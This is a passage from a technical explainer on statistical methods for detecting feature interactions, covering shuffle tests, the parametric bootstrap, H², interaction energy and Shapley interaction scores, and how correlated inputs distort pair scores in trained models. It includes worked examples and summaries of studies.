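calculated from the sample correlations. The arctanh transformation makes the statistic's spread nearly independent of the true correlations. With n₁ and n₂ people in the classes, its standard deviation is about √(1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3)). For example, correlations of 0.3 and 0.6 in two classes of 250 people differ by about 4.3 standard deviations.

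Before shuffling, the analyst rescales every feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 within each class. This removes the main effects and any differences in spread. The analyst then shuffles the class labels, keeping each person's feature values together, and recalculates T for every pair. The average number of shuffled scores above a cut-off estimates how many of the real scores above it are false, which gives an estimate of the false discovery rate. Without the rescaling, the shuffle would test whether the means, spreads and correlations were all equal.

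In simulations with 100 proteins and 250 people per class, the correlation test found more true pairs at a lower false discovery rate than a separate logistic regression for each pair. When the interacting proteins also had different averages in the two classes, logistic regression was worse at detecting them, while the correlation test was unaffected.

Simon and Tibshirani then compared 59 people with Crohn's disease and 42 healthy people, using 663 genes, which form 219,453 pairs. At an estimated false discovery rate of 10%, their test selected 2,570 pairs and logistic regression selected 15. No independent list of true interactions exists to check either result against. Some changes in correlation may also come from a third factor, such as age, that affects many genes. Simon and Tibshirani show how to adjust for such factors if the study measured them.

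The link between equal correlations and additive log odds relies on the normal distribution. Suppose the borrowers whose features spread evenly between −1 and 1 now default only when x₁ + x₂ is above 1. One in eight borrowers then defaults, and the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is −0.50 among defaulters and −0.23 among the rest. With 1,000 borrowers, T would typically be about three standard deviations from zero, even though a logistic model without an interaction can match the rule.

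### Rebuilding the outcomes from main effects

Residual shuffling and the parametric bootstrap leave the features and their correlations unchanged. Both create new outcomes from a model with main effects but no interaction.

For residual shuffling, the analyst fits a model with only main effects and calculates each row's residual, the actual outcome minus the prediction. The analyst then shuffles the residuals among the rows, adds them to the predictions, and recalculates the interaction score from these new outcomes. This preserves the fitted main effects but randomly reassigns whatever the model left unexplained, including any interaction, to different rows.

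*Detecting cord blood cell type-specific epigenetic associations with gestational diabetes mellitus* (2021) used this method to test interactions at many DNA sites. It shuffled the residuals in the same order for every site, which preserved the correlations between sites, and repeated the shuffle 100 times for each trait. *Gene–gene interaction detection with deep learning* (2022) applied the same idea to neural networks.

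Residual shuffling assumes that the residuals are interchangeable, which is a poor assumption for yes-or-no outcomes. In the first table of borrowers, the model predicts 0.2 or 0.8. A defaulter with a prediction of 0.2 has a residual of 0.8, and the shuffle may add that residual to someone else's prediction of 0.8, giving an outcome of 1.6 when it should be 0 or 1.

Residual shuffling also gives every group the same spread of residuals. For the 2,000 borrowers with warning flags, an analyst who shuffled residuals and used the raw interaction estimate would report a false interaction about 34% of the time, slightly more often than with label shuffling. Dividing the estimate by a standard error that allows for the groups' different spreads would help here too. *Interaction Testing* compares residual shuffling with the parametric bootstrap for continuous, count and binary outcomes, and notes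 that tests based on shuffling outcomes may not be even approximately valid.

The parametric bootstrap, which Bůžková and colleagues recommend, draws new outcomes at random instead of shuffling the observed ones. Broc, Evangelou and colleagues (2018) describe the steps in *Investigating Gene- and Pathway-environment Interaction analysis approaches*, a study of whether night work and genes that regulate the body clock interact in breast cancer.

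1. Fit a logistic regression with both main effects and no interaction.
2. Use it to calculate each person's probability of disease.
3. Draw a new outcome for each person with that probability.
4. Calculate the interaction statistic from the new outcomes, then repeat the draw many times.

In the first table of borrowers, everyone with x₁ = 0 would have a 20% chance of default in each simulated dataset, and everyone with x₁ = 1 an 80% chance. The simulated tables would resemble the real one and show interactions only by chance. To account for searching many pairs, the analyst can simulate outcomes from one model with the main effects of all features, then repeat the whole search on each simulated dataset.

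The result depends on modeling the main effects correctly. Suppose the outcome depends on x₁², but the analyst fits a straight line for x₁. If x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, then x₁² has a correlation of 0.88 with the product x₁x₂. The product would capture much of the x₁² effect that the line misses, and the test would detect an interaction that doesn't exist. Simon and Tibshirani raise this objection to pairwise logistic regression, and it applies equally to residual shuffling. Fitting curves for the main effects reduces the problem.

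The model also sets the output scale. *Learning epistatic polygenic phenotypes with Boolean interactions* (2024) notes that there is no unique statistical model of "no epistasis", partly because additivity depends on the scale. In the earlier example, applicants' missed payments and heavy card use each added 2 to the log odds. A bootstrap from a logistic model would correctly simulate no interaction, but shuffling residuals around a model that is additive in probability would treat the same pattern as an interaction.

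The choice of method does not always matter. *Assessing interactions between the associations of common genetic susceptibility variants* used the bootstrap to test 72 interactions between genetic variants and other risk factors for breast cancer. With 10,000 simulated datasets, the bootstrap's adjusted p-values matched those from a standard permutation test to two decimal places. The study used likelihood-ratio tests, which main effects distort very little in large samples, so the agreement does not show that shuffling is reliable with raw coefficients.

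The main objection to the bootstrap is computing time. Zhang and colleagues consider it too slow to run for every pair in a genome. But 50 features form only 1,225 pairs, so 1,000 simulated datasets would require about 1.2 million small regressions, which is manageable.

The table lists what each method keeps and the null hypothesis it tests.

| Method | What it keeps | What it removes | Null hypothesis |
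|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all outcomes | Correlations between features | Main effects and interaction | Complete null |
| Shuffle outcomes among rows with the same x₁ | Main effect of x₁ and correlations between features | Main effect of x₂ and interaction | x₂ has no effect at any value of x₁ |
| Shuffle outcomes together with the strongest feature | Main effect of the strongest feature | Other main effects, interaction, and the strongest feature's correlations with the rest | The other features add nothing |
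| Shuffle each feature within outcome classes (explicit test of epistasis) | Main effects | Interaction and all correlation within classes | Naive Bayes: features are independent within each class |
| Rescale features within classes, then shuffle class labels (Simon and Tibshirani) | Correlation averaged over both classes | Differences in mean, spread and correlation | The correlation is the same in both classes |
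| Shuffle residuals from a main-effects model | Fitted main effects and correlations between features | Interaction and anything else the model missed | No interaction on the model's scale, if the main effects are right and the residuals are interchangeable |
| Simulate outcomes from a main-effects model (parametric bootstrap) | Fitted main effects and correlations between features | Interaction and anything else the model missed | No interaction on the model's scale, if the main effects and the assumed randomness are right |

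## Measuring pair interactions inside a trained model

The shuffles and the bootstrap have to separate interactions from random variation in the outcomes. A fitted model is easier to examine because it normally gives the same output for the same input. An auditor studying only that model can query it as often as time allows and measure how far each pair of features departs from additivity. Because fitted models also fit noise in their training data, these scores rank the pairs but do not provide a cutoff between real and spurious interactions.

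### Building and scoring a surface

To build a partial-dependence surface, the auditor picks a few values of each feature. Gao and Sun use quantiles for a continuous feature and all the levels of a categorical one. Each pair of values defines a cell, which holds the model's average prediction over the rows of a dataset with the two features set to those values. Suppose the dataset has four rows. With x₁ set to 3 and x₂ set to 1, the model predicts 110, 125, 135 and 150, so that cell is 130.

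Suppose the other five cells match the earlier table in which one cell broke the additive pattern.

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 100 | 120 | 110 |
| x₁ = 2 | 90 | 110 | 100 |
| x₁ = 3 | 70 | 130 | 100 |
| Column mean | 86.7 | 120 | 103.3 |

To remove the main effects, the auditor subtracts the row mean and the column mean from each cell, then adds back the overall mean because the two subtractions removed it twice. The bottom-right cell becomes 130 − 100 − 120 + 103.3 = 13.3.

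| Residuals | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 6.7 | −6.7 |
| x₁ = 2 | 6.7 | −6.7 |
| x₁ = 3 | −13.3 | 13.3 |

If the table were additive, all six residuals would be zero. They are all nonzero here, even though changing one cell would make the table additive, because the best additive fit spreads the discrepancy over the whole table.

The interaction energy, Δ, is the mean square of the residuals, which is 88.9. Its square root, 9.4, is the typical size of the departure from additivity in the units of the prediction. The main effects have an energy too, M, the mean square of the row effects plus that of the column effects. It is 22.2 + 277.8 = 300. H² is the interaction's share of the total:

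H² = Δ/(M + Δ) = 88.9/388.9 = 0.23.

All these means weight the cells equally. For a categorical feature, Gao and Sun weight each level by how often it occurs. Friedman and Popescu (2008) introduced H² in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* and evaluated it at the pairs of values found in the data instead of on a grid. A grid can include combinations that no real record has, which is a problem when features are correlated.

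Computing these surfaces takes little time. With 12 values per feature, each surface has 144 cells. Filling the cells for all 1,225 pairs of 50 features, using 3,000 rows per cell, takes about 529 million predictions. Gao and Sun's models made about 7 million predictions per second on one graphics processor, so the whole job would take a little over a minute.

### How H² can rank a trivial pair first

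Because H² is a share, it depends on the main effects of the pair as well as on the interaction. Gao and Sun show the consequence with four independent inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model

f = 10x₁ + x₁x₂ + e·x₃x₄.

The true function is 10x₁ + x₁x₂. The last term is a fitting error, and e is a small positive number that shrinks as the model improves.

On the surface for x₁ and x₂, the last term averages to zero.

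| | x₂ = −1 | x₂ = +1 | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = −1 | −9 | −11 | −10 |
| x₁ = +1 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Column mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The residuals are all +1 or −1, so the interaction energy is 1. The main effect of x₁ has an energy of 100, so H² is 1/101, or about 0.01.

On the surface for x₃ and x₄, the first two terms average to zero, leaving cells of e or −e and no main effects. The interaction energy is e², and H² is e²/e² = 1, the maximum. If e is 0.001, the trivial pair has a millionth of the true pair's energy but 101 times its H². H² stays at 1 for any smaller nonzero e, and is undefined (0/0) when e is exactly 0.

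H² ranks the weaker of two interactions first whenever M/Δ is larger for the stronger one. In the example, M/Δ is 100 for the true pair and 0 for the trivial pair. Adding main effects to a model never changes the interaction energy, but it can push H² arbitrarily close to zero. If the first term were 100x₁, the true pair would still have an energy of 1, but its H² would be 1/10,001.

In the original paper, Friedman and Popescu warned that H² is appropriate for finding every departure from additivity, including weak ones, but does not necessarily reflect how much an interaction matters to the model. To measure that, they suggested dividing the numerator by the overall variation in the model's predictions. This divisor is the same for every pair, so the pairs are ranked by their numerators, which is essentially a ranking by energy.

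Gao and Sun also prove that energy ranks every interacting pair above every non-interacting pair if the root-mean-square error in each estimated surface is less than half the root-mean-square strength of the weakest true interaction. H² has no such guarantee, because it stays the same when an error surface shrinks without changing shape.

### The Shapley interaction score

Energy and H² describe a model's average behavior. A Shapley interaction score describes one prediction. For features i and j, it starts from a difference of four terms:

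f(with both) − f(with i) − f(with j) + f(with neither).

As in an ordinary Shapley value, the features named are fixed at their actual values and the prediction is averaged over the rest.

Take the model f = x₁x₂, with independent features that average 2 and 1, and a record with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 5.

| Features held at their actual values | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| x₁ | 3 × 1 = 3 |
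| x₂ | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Neither | 2 × 1 = 2 |

The score is 15 − 3 − 10 + 2 = 4, which equals (3 − 2) × (5 − 1), the product of the two features' distances from their averages. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives half of the score to each feature and defines a feature's main effect as its ordinary Shapley value minus that half. The Shapley values here are 3 and 10, so the main effects are 3 − 2 = 1 and 10 − 2 = 8.

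The score can distinguish the two lenders' models that produced identical reasons for a refusal. At the input (1, 1), the product x₁x₂ scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, while the additive model (x₁ + x₂)/2 scores 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.

With more than two features, the auditor computes the four-term difference for every subset of the other features, holding the features in that subset at their actual values. The differences are averaged within each subset size, then across sizes. With 50 features, each pair has 2⁴⁸ subsets, so the auditor must sample them or use a faster method suited to the type of model.

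To rank pairs for a whole model, the auditor can average the absolute scores over many records. Positive and negative scores would cancel in a plain average, as they do for single features. If the features are independent and the model has no interactions among three or more features, the mean square of a pair's scores equals its interaction energy, so ranking pairs by average absolute score should usually give similar results to ranking them by interaction energy.

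### What access each method needs

Any model that returns predictions is enough for energy, H² and a sampled Shapley score. Other methods need to open the model.

TreeSHAP works on tree models. To find the average prediction with some features held fixed, it follows the matching branch wherever a tree splits on a fixed feature. Elsewhere it averages both branches, weighted by the number of training rows that reached each one, so the auditor needs the trees and their row counts. The algorithm tracks all subsets in a single pass down the tree. For an interaction, Lundberg and colleagues compute the Shapley value of i once with j present and once with j absent, and assign half of the difference to each feature. TreeSHAP is much faster than sampling, which *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) estimates would have needed over three years of processor time to produce precise interaction values for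 one kidney-disease dataset.

Integrated Hessians uses second derivatives to measure interactions between pairs of features in a neural network. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) measure how the slope in one feature changes with another. They average this along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, then multiply by the distance that each feature moved. They average because a network's output may be flat around every real record, in which case derivatives taken only there would all be zero. Many networks use ReLU units, which are piecewise linear and have no usable second derivative, so Janizek and colleagues replace them with a smooth approximation, without retraining the network.

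The baseline affects how much of a product counts as interaction, and so does the method. For f = x₁x₂ with a baseline of zero, Integrated Hessians assigns half of the prediction to the interaction and a quarter to each main effect, while the four-term difference assigns all of it to the interaction. The sizes of the two scores therefore can't be compared directly, even where they rank pairs alike.

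Janizek and colleagues used the method to compare two models that judged the sentence "this movie was not bad". The language model DistilBERT rated it positive and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler network rated it negative, and most of its interactions were negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) presents Neural Interaction Detection, a method that uses only a network's learned weights. Two features can interact only if their paths through the network meet at a nonlinear unit, so the method looks for strong weights along paths that meet. It works only on plain feed-forward networks, and Janizek and colleagues point out that it cannot handle the attention layers of a language model.

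Archipelago, introduced in *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020), uses only the model's predictions. It first detects interactions by summing an approximate measure over many records, as *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) describes. It then gives each detected group of features an attribution, which *H-Sets* (2026) gives as the prediction with the group at its actual values and everything else at a baseline, minus the prediction with everything at the baseline. This attribution measures the group's joint effect, which can be nonzero even without an interaction. For the additive model (x₁ + x₂)/2 at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, it equals 1 although the features do not interact, so auditors should not use it to rank interactions.

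### How well the scores rank true pairs

Gao and Sun compared these scores on twelve functions with known interactions, using 10,000 rows and 32 random seeds for each function. The last column of the table gives the share of true pairs that each score placed in its top 15.

| Score | Model | Access | Recall in the top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction energy | XGBoost | Predictions | 0.88 |
| TreeSHAP | XGBoost | Trees and row counts | 0.87 |
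| H² | XGBoost | Predictions | 0.48 |
| Interaction energy | Neural network | Predictions | 0.95 |
| Integrated Hessians | Neural network | Second derivatives | 0.94 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | Neural network | Weights | 0.67 |

Archipelago scored 0.77, though Gao and Sun ran it from its reference software and do not list the model they tested it on. The differences of 0.01 are too small to matter. A score based on predictions alone did as well as the best scores that use the model's internals, which is the useful result for an auditor.

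Energy and H² used the same fitted models and the same grids, so the gap between them comes from the division in H². Across 353,744 comparisons of a true pair with a false one, energy put 99.4% in the right order, and H² reversed 7.5% of those. In a run with 425 false pairs, that rate places about 32 of them ahead of the average true pair.

Most of the false pairs in the top 15 of H² resemble x₃ and x₄ in the worked example, since 88% of them joined two features that had no effect on the outcome. In one run with ten true pairs, those pairs had the ten highest energies, but only five reached the top 15 of H². The other ten places were filled by pairs of irrelevant features whose energies were at least 10,000 times smaller than that of the weakest true pair.

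Greenwell and colleagues fitted boosted trees to data in which only x₁ and x₂ interact. H² ranked the pairs (x₈, x₉) and (x₇, x₁₀) highest, although none of these four features affected the outcome. Oh took as many top-ranked pairs as there were true interactions and measured what share were correct. All of H²'s top pairs were correct when Oh applied it to the true function or to a random forest, but only 54% were correct for XGBoost and 15% for a neural network. With Shapley interaction scores, averaged over predictions, all the top pairs were correct every time.

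Ten of the benchmark's twelve functions come from a test suite that Chen and colleagues also used. The suite splits each higher-order term into pairs and counts them all as true interactions. Gao and Sun calculated that 40 of the 104 pairs counted as true in these ten functions have a strength below 2% of the function's spread, and that two of them do not interact at all over the range of the data. Missing such pairs is not a serious mistake. The features in the ten functions are independent and the outcomes contain no noise, so real audits will be harder for every method.

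### How a pair interacts

A high score gives little information about the shape of the interaction. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find that shape for one chosen feature at a time.

SAILS divides the range of the chosen feature into intervals. For each record in an interval, it moves the feature from the lower edge to the upper edge and calculates the change in the prediction per unit of the feature. For example, if the model is x₁³ + x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂, the slope in x₁ is 3x₁² + 0.5x₂. Within a narrow interval of x₁, the 3x₁² term is nearly constant, so differences between records must come from the interaction with x₂. SAILS then fits a smooth curve for each of the other features to these differences, which separates their contributions.

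Comparing the curves across intervals shows the type of interaction. If a partner's curve is the same in every interval, the interaction is linear in the chosen feature. If the curves have the same shape but different heights, the interaction is a product of one function of each feature. If the shape changes, as for sin(πx₁x₂), the interaction has neither form, and SAILS reconstructs and plots it directly.

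In simulations with independent features and only two-way interactions, the method sorted the types perfectly. It still detected partners well when features were correlated, but strong correlations disrupted its recognition of products, as did any interaction among three or more features.

Heiß and colleagues applied SAILS to an XGBoost model of electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco, with solar radiation as the chosen feature. The model predicted extra consumption when radiation and temperature were both low, which fits a need for lighting and heating, and when both were high, which fits a need for cooling. A single interaction score would not reveal that pattern. But SAILS also flagged all six other features as interacting with radiation, with p-values from 10⁻¹⁰ down to 10⁻²⁵⁰. Heiß and colleagues treat these values as a heuristic because the model's predictions lack the random noise that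 the test assumes. The method is therefore better suited to describing pairs an auditor has already chosen than to choosing them.

Oh addresses the same gap for single predictions. Suppose lenders' records have two independent flags, each present half of the time. One lender refuses anyone with either flag, and the applicant has both. Another lender refuses only people with both flags, and the applicant has just the first. The table gives the average chance of refusal at each step of the four-term difference.

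| Flags held at the applicant's values | Refuses for either flag; applicant has both | Refuses only for both; applicant has the first |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0 |
| First | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Interaction score | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The scores are equal, but the first applicant would have to clear both flags to avoid refusal, and the second applicant was not refused.

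Oh separates such cases by comparing three effects. The standalone effect of the first flag, measured while everything else varies, is +0.25 for both applicants. Its in-context effect, measured with everything else at its actual value, is 0 for both. Only the third effect, that of the rest of the record without the first flag, differs between the applicants. It is +0.25 for the first applicant because the second flag is enough to cause a refusal, so Oh labels the first flag redundant. It is −0.25 for the second applicant because the missing second flag prevents a refusal, so Oh labels the first flag gated. The other labels are inactive, standalone, amplified and reversed.

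On fitted models, a rule that used only the feature's own Shapley value and the pair's interaction score never distinguished redundant features from gated ones. Oh's labels were right for 74% of the redundant cases and 76% of the gated ones. Most of the benefit comes from checking the rest of the record, since Oh's labeling rule did about as well when applied to Shapley scores. Oh's pair score was slightly less accurate than the established Shapley scores at finding interactions, so it makes sense to apply the labels after the auditor has found the pairs.

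### Interactions that pair scores miss

A partial-dependence surface can average away an interaction among three features, as in the earlier example f = x₁x₂x₃. If each input is +1 or −1 at random, the table for x₁ and x₂ has an interaction energy of 1 for every data row, but the signs of its entries flip with x₃, so the averaged table has an energy of 0. The same happens if two features interact in opposite directions in two equally large groups of customers. An auditor can detect both cases by calculating the energy of each data row's table before averaging the tables.

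The Shapley interaction score responds to the three-way product. At (1, 1, 1), the four-term difference for x₁ and x₂ is 0 when x₃ varies and 1 when x₃ is fixed, which gives a score of 0.5. However, a two-way interaction of half the size would give the same score. The method also assigns main effects to a model that has none. Each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3, and subtracting the 1/4 it receives from each of its two pairs leaves a main effect of −1/6.

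Friedman and Popescu give two more statistics. The first measures whether a feature interacts with any others by comparing the model's predictions with the sum of two parts, one that depends only on that feature and one that depends on all the others. This statistic is 1 for x₁ in the three-way product. A feature with a high value but no high pair scores is probably part of a larger interaction. The second statistic extends H² to three features by removing the main effects and all three pair effects from a three-way surface. In a simulation with 100 features, they used the first statistic to find the five features that interacted, pair scores to find the partners of x₁, and the three-way statistic to show that x₁, x₂ and x₃ acted as a group.

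Searching all triples directly is slower but feasible. Fifty features form 19,600 triples, and a grid of 12 values per feature gives each triple 1,728 cells. Scoring all the triples with 3,000 rows per cell would take about four hours at the speed of Gao and Sun's models.

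## What correlated inputs do to pair scores

Interaction energy, H² and Shapley interaction scores all set some features to chosen values and leave the others as they are. This is harmless when inputs are independent, because any combination of values could occur in a real record. When inputs are correlated, the same step creates records unlike any in the training data, and the score then depends partly on how the model extrapolates. Correlation also means that an interaction and an additive curve, or two different pairs, may fit the training data almost equally well. Better queries cannot solve this problem, because the data do not show which is right.

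### Inputs that the model never saw

Suppose two features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. They differ by more than 1.34 in about 0.27% of real records. After an auditor shuffles one of them, they differ by that much in 34% of records. Likewise, if the auditor fills a grid with 12 quantiles per feature, about a third of the 144 cells combine values at least that far apart.

Pair scores are especially vulnerable to correlated inputs because they compare every combination of two features' values, including any that never occur in the data. For example, if a model predicts medical costs from two yes-or-no features, a pair score compares its predictions for all four combinations.

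| | Not retired | Retired |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 100 | 130 |
| Child | 60 | No records |

An additive model would predict 90 for a retired child. A decision tree that separates children from adults first would not split the children by retirement, because no child in the data is retired, so it would predict 60. The interaction in the tree is 60 − 60 − 130 + 100 = −30. Both models fit every real record equally well, and the whole interaction comes from a prediction about people who don't exist.

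Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, showed how much correlated inputs can distort a ranking of single features. They simulated ten features, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and an outcome that was a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The correct ranking therefore followed the size of the weights. Features x₁ to x₅ each had a weight of 1, and x₉ had a weight of 1.2. When the features were independent, permutation importance gave the same order for linear regression, random forests and neural networks.

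Hooker and Mentch then gave x₁ and x₂ a correlation of 0.9. With 2,000 rows, the forests and networks ranked both features above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above x₉ too. Linear regression kept the correct order. They conclude that the distortion requires both correlated features and a flexible model. More data reduced the distortion, but in a version with smaller weights on x₁ and x₂, strong correlation still raised their ranks in fairly large samples.

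A simpler simulation shows what happens inside the trees. The outcome was x₁ plus noise, x₂ had no effect, and a forest was trained on 200 rows in which x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9. A tree divides the input space into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training rows in each one. Almost no rows have a high x₁ and a low x₂, so the rectangle that covers that corner has to include rows from elsewhere. Those rows have high values of both features in some trees and low values of both in others.

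For a row with both features at 0.9, the forest predicts about 0.9. Shuffling changes x₂ to 0.1, which should make no difference. But if half of the trees now use rows near (0.9, 0.9) and half use rows near (0.1, 0.1), the prediction falls to 0.5, so the error rises and x₂ appears to matter.

Neural networks have a different weakness. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data of this kind, the networks' predictions differed much more in the empty corners than near the data. A pair score from any one network would include some of that variation.

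Regression isn't always safe either. It did well in the ten-feature test because the true relationship was a straight line, which it extended correctly. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) fitted 1970s Boston house prices with a regression that included products of features, which can grow very large outside the data. For a house worth 8,800 dollars, SHAP attributed 448,000 dollars to the property-tax rate. The calculation had averaged in predictions as low as minus one million dollars.

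### Restricted permutation

Restricted permutation gives each record only new values that are plausible given its other features. Borgonovo and colleagues do this in four steps.

1. Convert each feature to a normal scale according to the rank of its values.
2. Predict the chosen feature from the others on that scale, and record each row's residual.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the rows and add them back to the predictions.
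4. Convert the results to the original units.

The conversion keeps new values within the observed range, while shuffling the raw residuals can produce values outside it. If the converted features are jointly normal, the new records have exactly the same distribution as the real ones.

Borgonovo and colleagues reran the ten-feature test with this method. For the linear model and the network, the scores nearly matched those calculated from the true function. The forest's scores varied more, but the forest also predicted less accurately. In this rerun, ordinary shuffling inflated the importance of x₁ and x₂ only for the forest, so the inflation seen with networks in the 2019 simulations may depend on how well the network fits.

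The effect was much larger in the Boston regression. The importance of a feature that measures land zoned for large lots fell from about 220 to 0.72. Shuffling knockoffs, which are synthetic copies that preserve the correlations, lowered the importance only to 54.

Restricting the shuffle also changes what the score measures. In the ten-feature test, the correct restricted score for x₁ is 0.033, compared with 0.167 when the features are independent. This puts x₁ below a feature with half its weight, which scores 0.044. The score for x₁ is low because x₂ nearly determines x₁, which leaves little variation to shuffle. The restricted score measures the information that only x₁ provides, so a low value does not mean the model ignores x₁.

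Shuffling x₁ and x₂ together, so that each row receives both values from the same donor row, gives a score of about 0.63, which could not be predicted from their restricted scores of 0.033 each. Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle pairs jointly and then retrain the model. Their advice supports looking at pairs, but the joint effect here is caused by correlation, since the true function has no interaction.

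They also tested three single-feature methods that retrain the model after dropping a feature, shuffling it, or replacing it with plausible values. All three gave similar rankings to restricted shuffling. In data on bicycle rentals, temperature looked important under the forest's default score but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and retrained. Retraining keeps every prediction close to real data, but it measures how much the learning algorithm depends on a feature. An auditor of one deployed model still needs to know how that model uses temperature.

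Restricting a pair's surface to plausible cells is harder. Subtracting row and column averages removes the main effects exactly only if each cell's weight is a row weight times a column weight, and dropping the implausible cells breaks that rule. SAILS avoids the full grid by moving one feature a short distance from its real value. Heiß and colleagues included a noise feature with a correlation of about 0.85 to the feature under study, and SAILS correctly detected no interaction between the two. That test used the true function in place of a trained model, so it shows that the measurement itself adds no false pair, though a trained model may still contain one.

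### Interaction or curvature

Even a perfect measurement can only describe the function that the model learned, and correlated data may not determine that function. Suppose again that x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. Then x₂ can be written as 0.9x₁ + √0.19·z, where z is standard normal and independent of x₁. Multiplying by x₁ gives

x₁x₂ = 0.9x₁² + √0.19·x₁z.

The variance of x₁² is 2, so the first part has a variance of 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. The second part has a variance of 0.19 and is uncorrelated with the first. The square therefore accounts for 1.62/1.81, or 89.5%, of the variance of the product. The correlation between x₁x₂ and x₁² is the square root of this share, about 0.95. If the features have correlation ρ, the correlation between x₁x₂ and x₁² is √2·ρ/√(1 + ρ²).

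An additive model can do better still by using curves for both features. The best additive approximation to x₁x₂ is about 0.497(x₁² + x₂²) − 0.094, which explains 98.9% of the variance. The table compares the two functions.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ | Best additive approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −2 | −4 | 3.9 |

The functions have nearly the same values in the first three rows, where most of the data lie. They differ greatly at (2, −2), where the difference between the two features is almost nine standard deviations from its mean. No realistic dataset would include such a record. Yet on a fine grid of quantiles, the product has an interaction energy of 1 and the approximation has 0.

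More data can settle the question, but estimating the interaction takes about 50 times as many rows as it would with independent features, for the same precision. This is because, after an analyst allows for curves in both features, only 0.02 of the product's variance remains, compared with 1 if the features are independent.

When inputs are correlated, a model may represent a curved main effect as an interaction, or a real interaction as two curved main effects. In *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, Friedman and Popescu warn that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial interactions that the true function lacks. To favor main effects over interactions in tree models, they multiply the benefit of any split that reuses a feature already on its path by a number greater than 1. They recommend the largest multiplier that doesn't reduce accuracy on held-out data.

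This makes two correlated features less likely to appear in the same rule, though they can still enter the model separately. That preference is sensible if the goal is to describe the data simply, but the data do not rule out an interaction between the features. The remedy also cannot help an auditor whose model is already trained.

An auditor can check whether a score depends on the empty part of the grid. One way is to count the real records in each cell, fit the best additive table with those counts as weights, and calculate the weighted mean square of the residuals. For x₁x₂ in the example, this weighting lowers the score from 1 to about 0.02. A large drop means that the interaction has little effect on the kinds of record the model normally receives, though the model may still contain it.

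### Proxy pairs

Correlation can also make the wrong pair of features appear to interact. Gao and Sun tested this with an outcome that contained the interaction x₁x₂, small main effects and noise. They added a noisy copy of each feature (c₁ and c₂) that had a correlation of 0.9 with the original and no effect of its own. Three pairs could then stand in for the true one: x₁ with c₂, c₁ with x₂, and c₁ with c₂.

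A score calculated directly from the data would hardly separate the true pair from its proxies. If x₁ and x₂ are independent, the products x₁c₂ and c₁x₂ each have a correlation of 0.9 with x₁x₂, and c₁c₂ has a correlation of 0.81. For an outcome of x₁x₂ plus noise, JCIS would therefore give the first two proxies 90% of the true pair's score and the third 81%.

Gao and Sun instead searched trained models for interactions that a second model had also learned. With XGBoost and 50 features, the search returned the true pair and two proxies in 19 of 20 runs. With a neural network, it returned only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs, which covered three different feature counts. A competing method based on knockoffs missed the true pair in 45% to 80% of runs.

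XGBoost reproduced the proxies at only about a seventh of the true pair's strength, so the true pair stood out much more clearly than in a ranking based on the raw data. Choosing a cutoff was difficult, however. The search kept only interactions with a strength of at least 2% of the spread of the model's predictions. Raising this to 10% removed nearly all the XGBoost proxies, but in a separate benchmark it also removed 84% of the true pairs that had passed a 2% strength threshold.

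The network's better result also depended on the cut-off. With 50 features and a cut-off of 1% instead of 2%, an average of 36% of the pairs on its lists were false. The network seems to have learned the same proxies more weakly.

A small example shows how a proxy can be false of the data and true of the model. Suppose the true function is x₁x₂, but the model learned

f = 0.875x₁x₂ + 0.125c₁x₂.

This substitution adds only about 0.003 to the mean squared error, compared with 0.0625 from the noise in Gao and Sun's simulation. Changing c₁ while keeping x₁ fixed has no effect in the process that generated the data, but raising c₁ by one unit changes the model's prediction by 0.125x₂. The effect of c₁ in the model therefore depends on x₂.

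If c₁ is a field on a loan application, an applicant who corrects an error in it will receive a different score. An audit of this model should therefore report the pair, even though the pair does not reflect a fact about borrowers.

Training the same algorithm again may not remove the proxy, but Gao and Sun suggest that training a different kind of model might, since their networks relied on the copies much less than XGBoost did. They did not test this, and they point out that comparing the two kinds of model would also drop any true interaction that only one of them can represent.

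### Which values should replace a feature

The two versions of the Shapley calculation described earlier differ in how they choose values for the features not yet fixed, and researchers disagree about which is better. Overall replacement ignores correlations and draws the values from the whole dataset. Conditional replacement keeps correlations by drawing the values only from records that match the fixed features. If a record shows an income of 20,000 dollars, overall replacement draws from everyone's rents, while conditional replacement draws only from the rents of people with that income.

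The choice matters more for pairs than for single features. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, show that conditional replacement can produce an interaction in a purely linear model. One example is the model x₁ + x₂ with standard normal features that have a correlation of 0.9, evaluated on a record where both features equal 1.

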